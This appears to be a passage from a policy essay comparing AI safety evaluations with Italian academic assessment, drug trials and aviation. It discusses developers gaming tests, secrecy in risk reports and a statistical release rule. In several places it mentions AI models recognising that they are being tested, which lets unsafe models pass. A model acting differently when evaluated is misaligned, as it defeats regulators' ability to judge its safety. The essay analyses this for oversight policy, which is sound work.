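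METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public statement understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the number was not false, and the statement is weak evidence of deliberate gaming. Crossing the threshold would not have stopped a release, so the company had less to gain than a scholar just short of the ASN's requirements. If a company can leave readers with the wrong impression when little depends on the result, officials should expect at least as much trouble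 when a release depends on it.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR see the private version, since the public would not otherwise know about the difference. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR did not endorse this argument and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

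Outsiders can find some weaknesses in a risk report without seeing all the data. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting, among other things, to the size and wording of a staff survey. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. Readers could tell that the survey was weak, but they could not judge whether the other evidence made up for it.

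Secrecy makes gaming harder to detect than it was in Italy, but how much developers can keep secret depends partly on the law, unlike the difficulty of measuring rare failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic to see the full report. A government could also let its own experts read the evidence while keeping commercial details confidential. The public would still have to trust the experts' judgement, but the developer would no longer decide what the regulator could see.

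### A shared pot or a fixed standard

Universities share a fixed sum, so if they all raised their VQR scores equally by gaming, each would get the same share as before. A safety standard would more likely resemble the later ASN thresholds, which any number of people could pass. If every developer gamed such a standard, every model would pass, including any dangerous ones.

Gaming a fixed standard is therefore more harmful, but developers may feel less pressure to do it. Padding could raise the ASN's original medians for everyone, but a fixed limit on cheating stays the same when a rival games the test, so a developer that has met it honestly does not have to respond.

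This relief is only partial, because developers still compete to reach customers first, even if they don't compete for a pass or for the highest score. An honest developer could lose a lot of business if a rival gets its model to market two months earlier by gaming a test.

### Years between rounds, months between models

Gaming the evaluation was slow in Italy, where scholars usually needed at least half a year to publish a paper with extra self-citations. A developer can change a model's training, run the test again and see the result much sooner.

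AI rules and tests also go out of date faster. ANVUR could spend more than a year on a VQR round because a paper from 2020 doesn't change while reviewers discuss it. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the review covers. Four days later, Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz places the system card for another, Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before that report. A careful and correct evaluation can therefore describe a model that the company has already replaced.

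METR also found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement well. The ASN had almost the opposite problem, because it kept using much the same measures long after scholars had learned to raise their scores on them.

Short development cycles have one advantage for regulators. The ministry took four years to replace the ASN medians, and researchers needed more years of citation data to see what had happened. An AI regulator that found a faulty test could fix it before the next model and learn within months whether developers had changed their behaviour. Without the staff and legal power to act that quickly, it would stay behind developers that can adapt in weeks. Each new test would also make comparisons with earlier models harder.

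### What a mistake costs

If the ASN wrongly approved a weak chemist, the chemist usually still had to win a post, and the worst likely result was a poor professor. Wrongly rejecting a good chemist could damage a career. These harms were serious but limited. Wrongly approving an AI model could do far more damage, and delaying a safe one could also cost its developer a lot of money and deprive people of its benefits.

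Kaur uses a standard rule to weigh the two mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. After seeing the test results, a regulator should allow the release only if

P(unsafe) / P(acceptable) ≤ 1 / *L*

If releasing an unsafe model would cost €10 billion and delaying an acceptable one would cost €100 million, *L* is 100. The model must then be at least 100 times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model fails in 0.1% of trials, an acceptable one fails half as often, and the regulator initially considers them equally likely. The regulator would need 9,204 trials without a failure to reach that threshold. If both failure rates were a tenth as high, it would need 92,097.

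These figures assume that nobody games the test, and even a small chance of gaming can make them useless. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an unsafe model would pass because its developer gamed the test or because the model recognised the test. If the regulator again starts from even odds, the odds that a model is unsafe after passing are at least 2 to 100. That is at least twice the limit, however many trials the regulator runs. The regulator would have to reduce the chance of gaming or find a different kind of evidence.

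If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is one to one, and a 2% chance of gaming hardly matters. Italy was much closer to this situation. The VQR could still work with many wrong grades because universities' averages remained useful, and the ASN could still work with some padded records because hiring committees made a second judgement. Far fewer errors are acceptable in a test meant to keep dangerous models from the public.

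Nobody knows *L* for a new model with much precision. A developer will probably prefer a lower figure than the public would, because a delay mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Being too strict also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early but leave people unprotected if they wait.

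### Could developers leave?

Italian scholars who missed the thresholds could look for work abroad. AI developers would often gain little by moving their head office, because the EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. A developer could avoid a European test by not selling the model in Europe, but it would lose its customers there.

An AI developer that can leave a country's market has less need to game a safety test there, but more influence over how strict the test is. An Italian chemist could not have persuaded the ministry to lower the h-index threshold by threatening to move to France. But a government might well ease a safety test to keep a leading model available to its businesses, especially if companies in neighbouring countries could already use it.

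A national rule that ties permission to evaluation results is also less protective for AI than it was for professorships, unless other countries adopt similar rules. A weak chemist who found a post in Lyon did no harm to students in Bari, but a model released only outside Italy could still help someone attack an Italian power company.

### Are drugs or aircraft a closer precedent?

Drug approval is a closer precedent than Italy on several of these points. A drug company tests its own product, holds most of the data and gains if a trial finds no harm. It also has to meet a standard rather than win a share of a fixed sum. Drug trials have the same difficulty with rare failures. By the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, if none of 3,000 patients has a severe reaction, the drug could still cause one in about every 1,000 people.

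Kaur recounts that drug regulators at first took the absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led them to require larger trials that companies register in advance. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, so it helps against the kind of selection that Meta practised on Chatbot Arena. An AI developer could likewise be required to announce which version it will test, how many trials it will run and what will count as a failure.

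AI test results need to predict what happens in real use, just as a drug that lowers blood pressure is useful mainly if the lower reading predicts fewer strokes in the patients who will take it. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the prompts are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

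Drug approval is a poorer guide to dealing with models that detect when they are being tested, and with the speed of AI development. A pill does not become safer because it is in a trial, and its manufacturer cannot replace it with a more powerful version every few months and still call it the same product.

Aviation is closer to AI in how much harm a wrong approval can do, and OpenAI has already borrowed the idea of a safety case partly from that industry. A safety case relies on more than the number of trials without a failure, so it is useful for failures too rare to observe in testing. However, engineers can explain how an aircraft's parts and backup systems work and test them separately. Nobody can yet do this fully for a leading AI model, so for now aviation helps developers more with deciding what to prove than with proving it.
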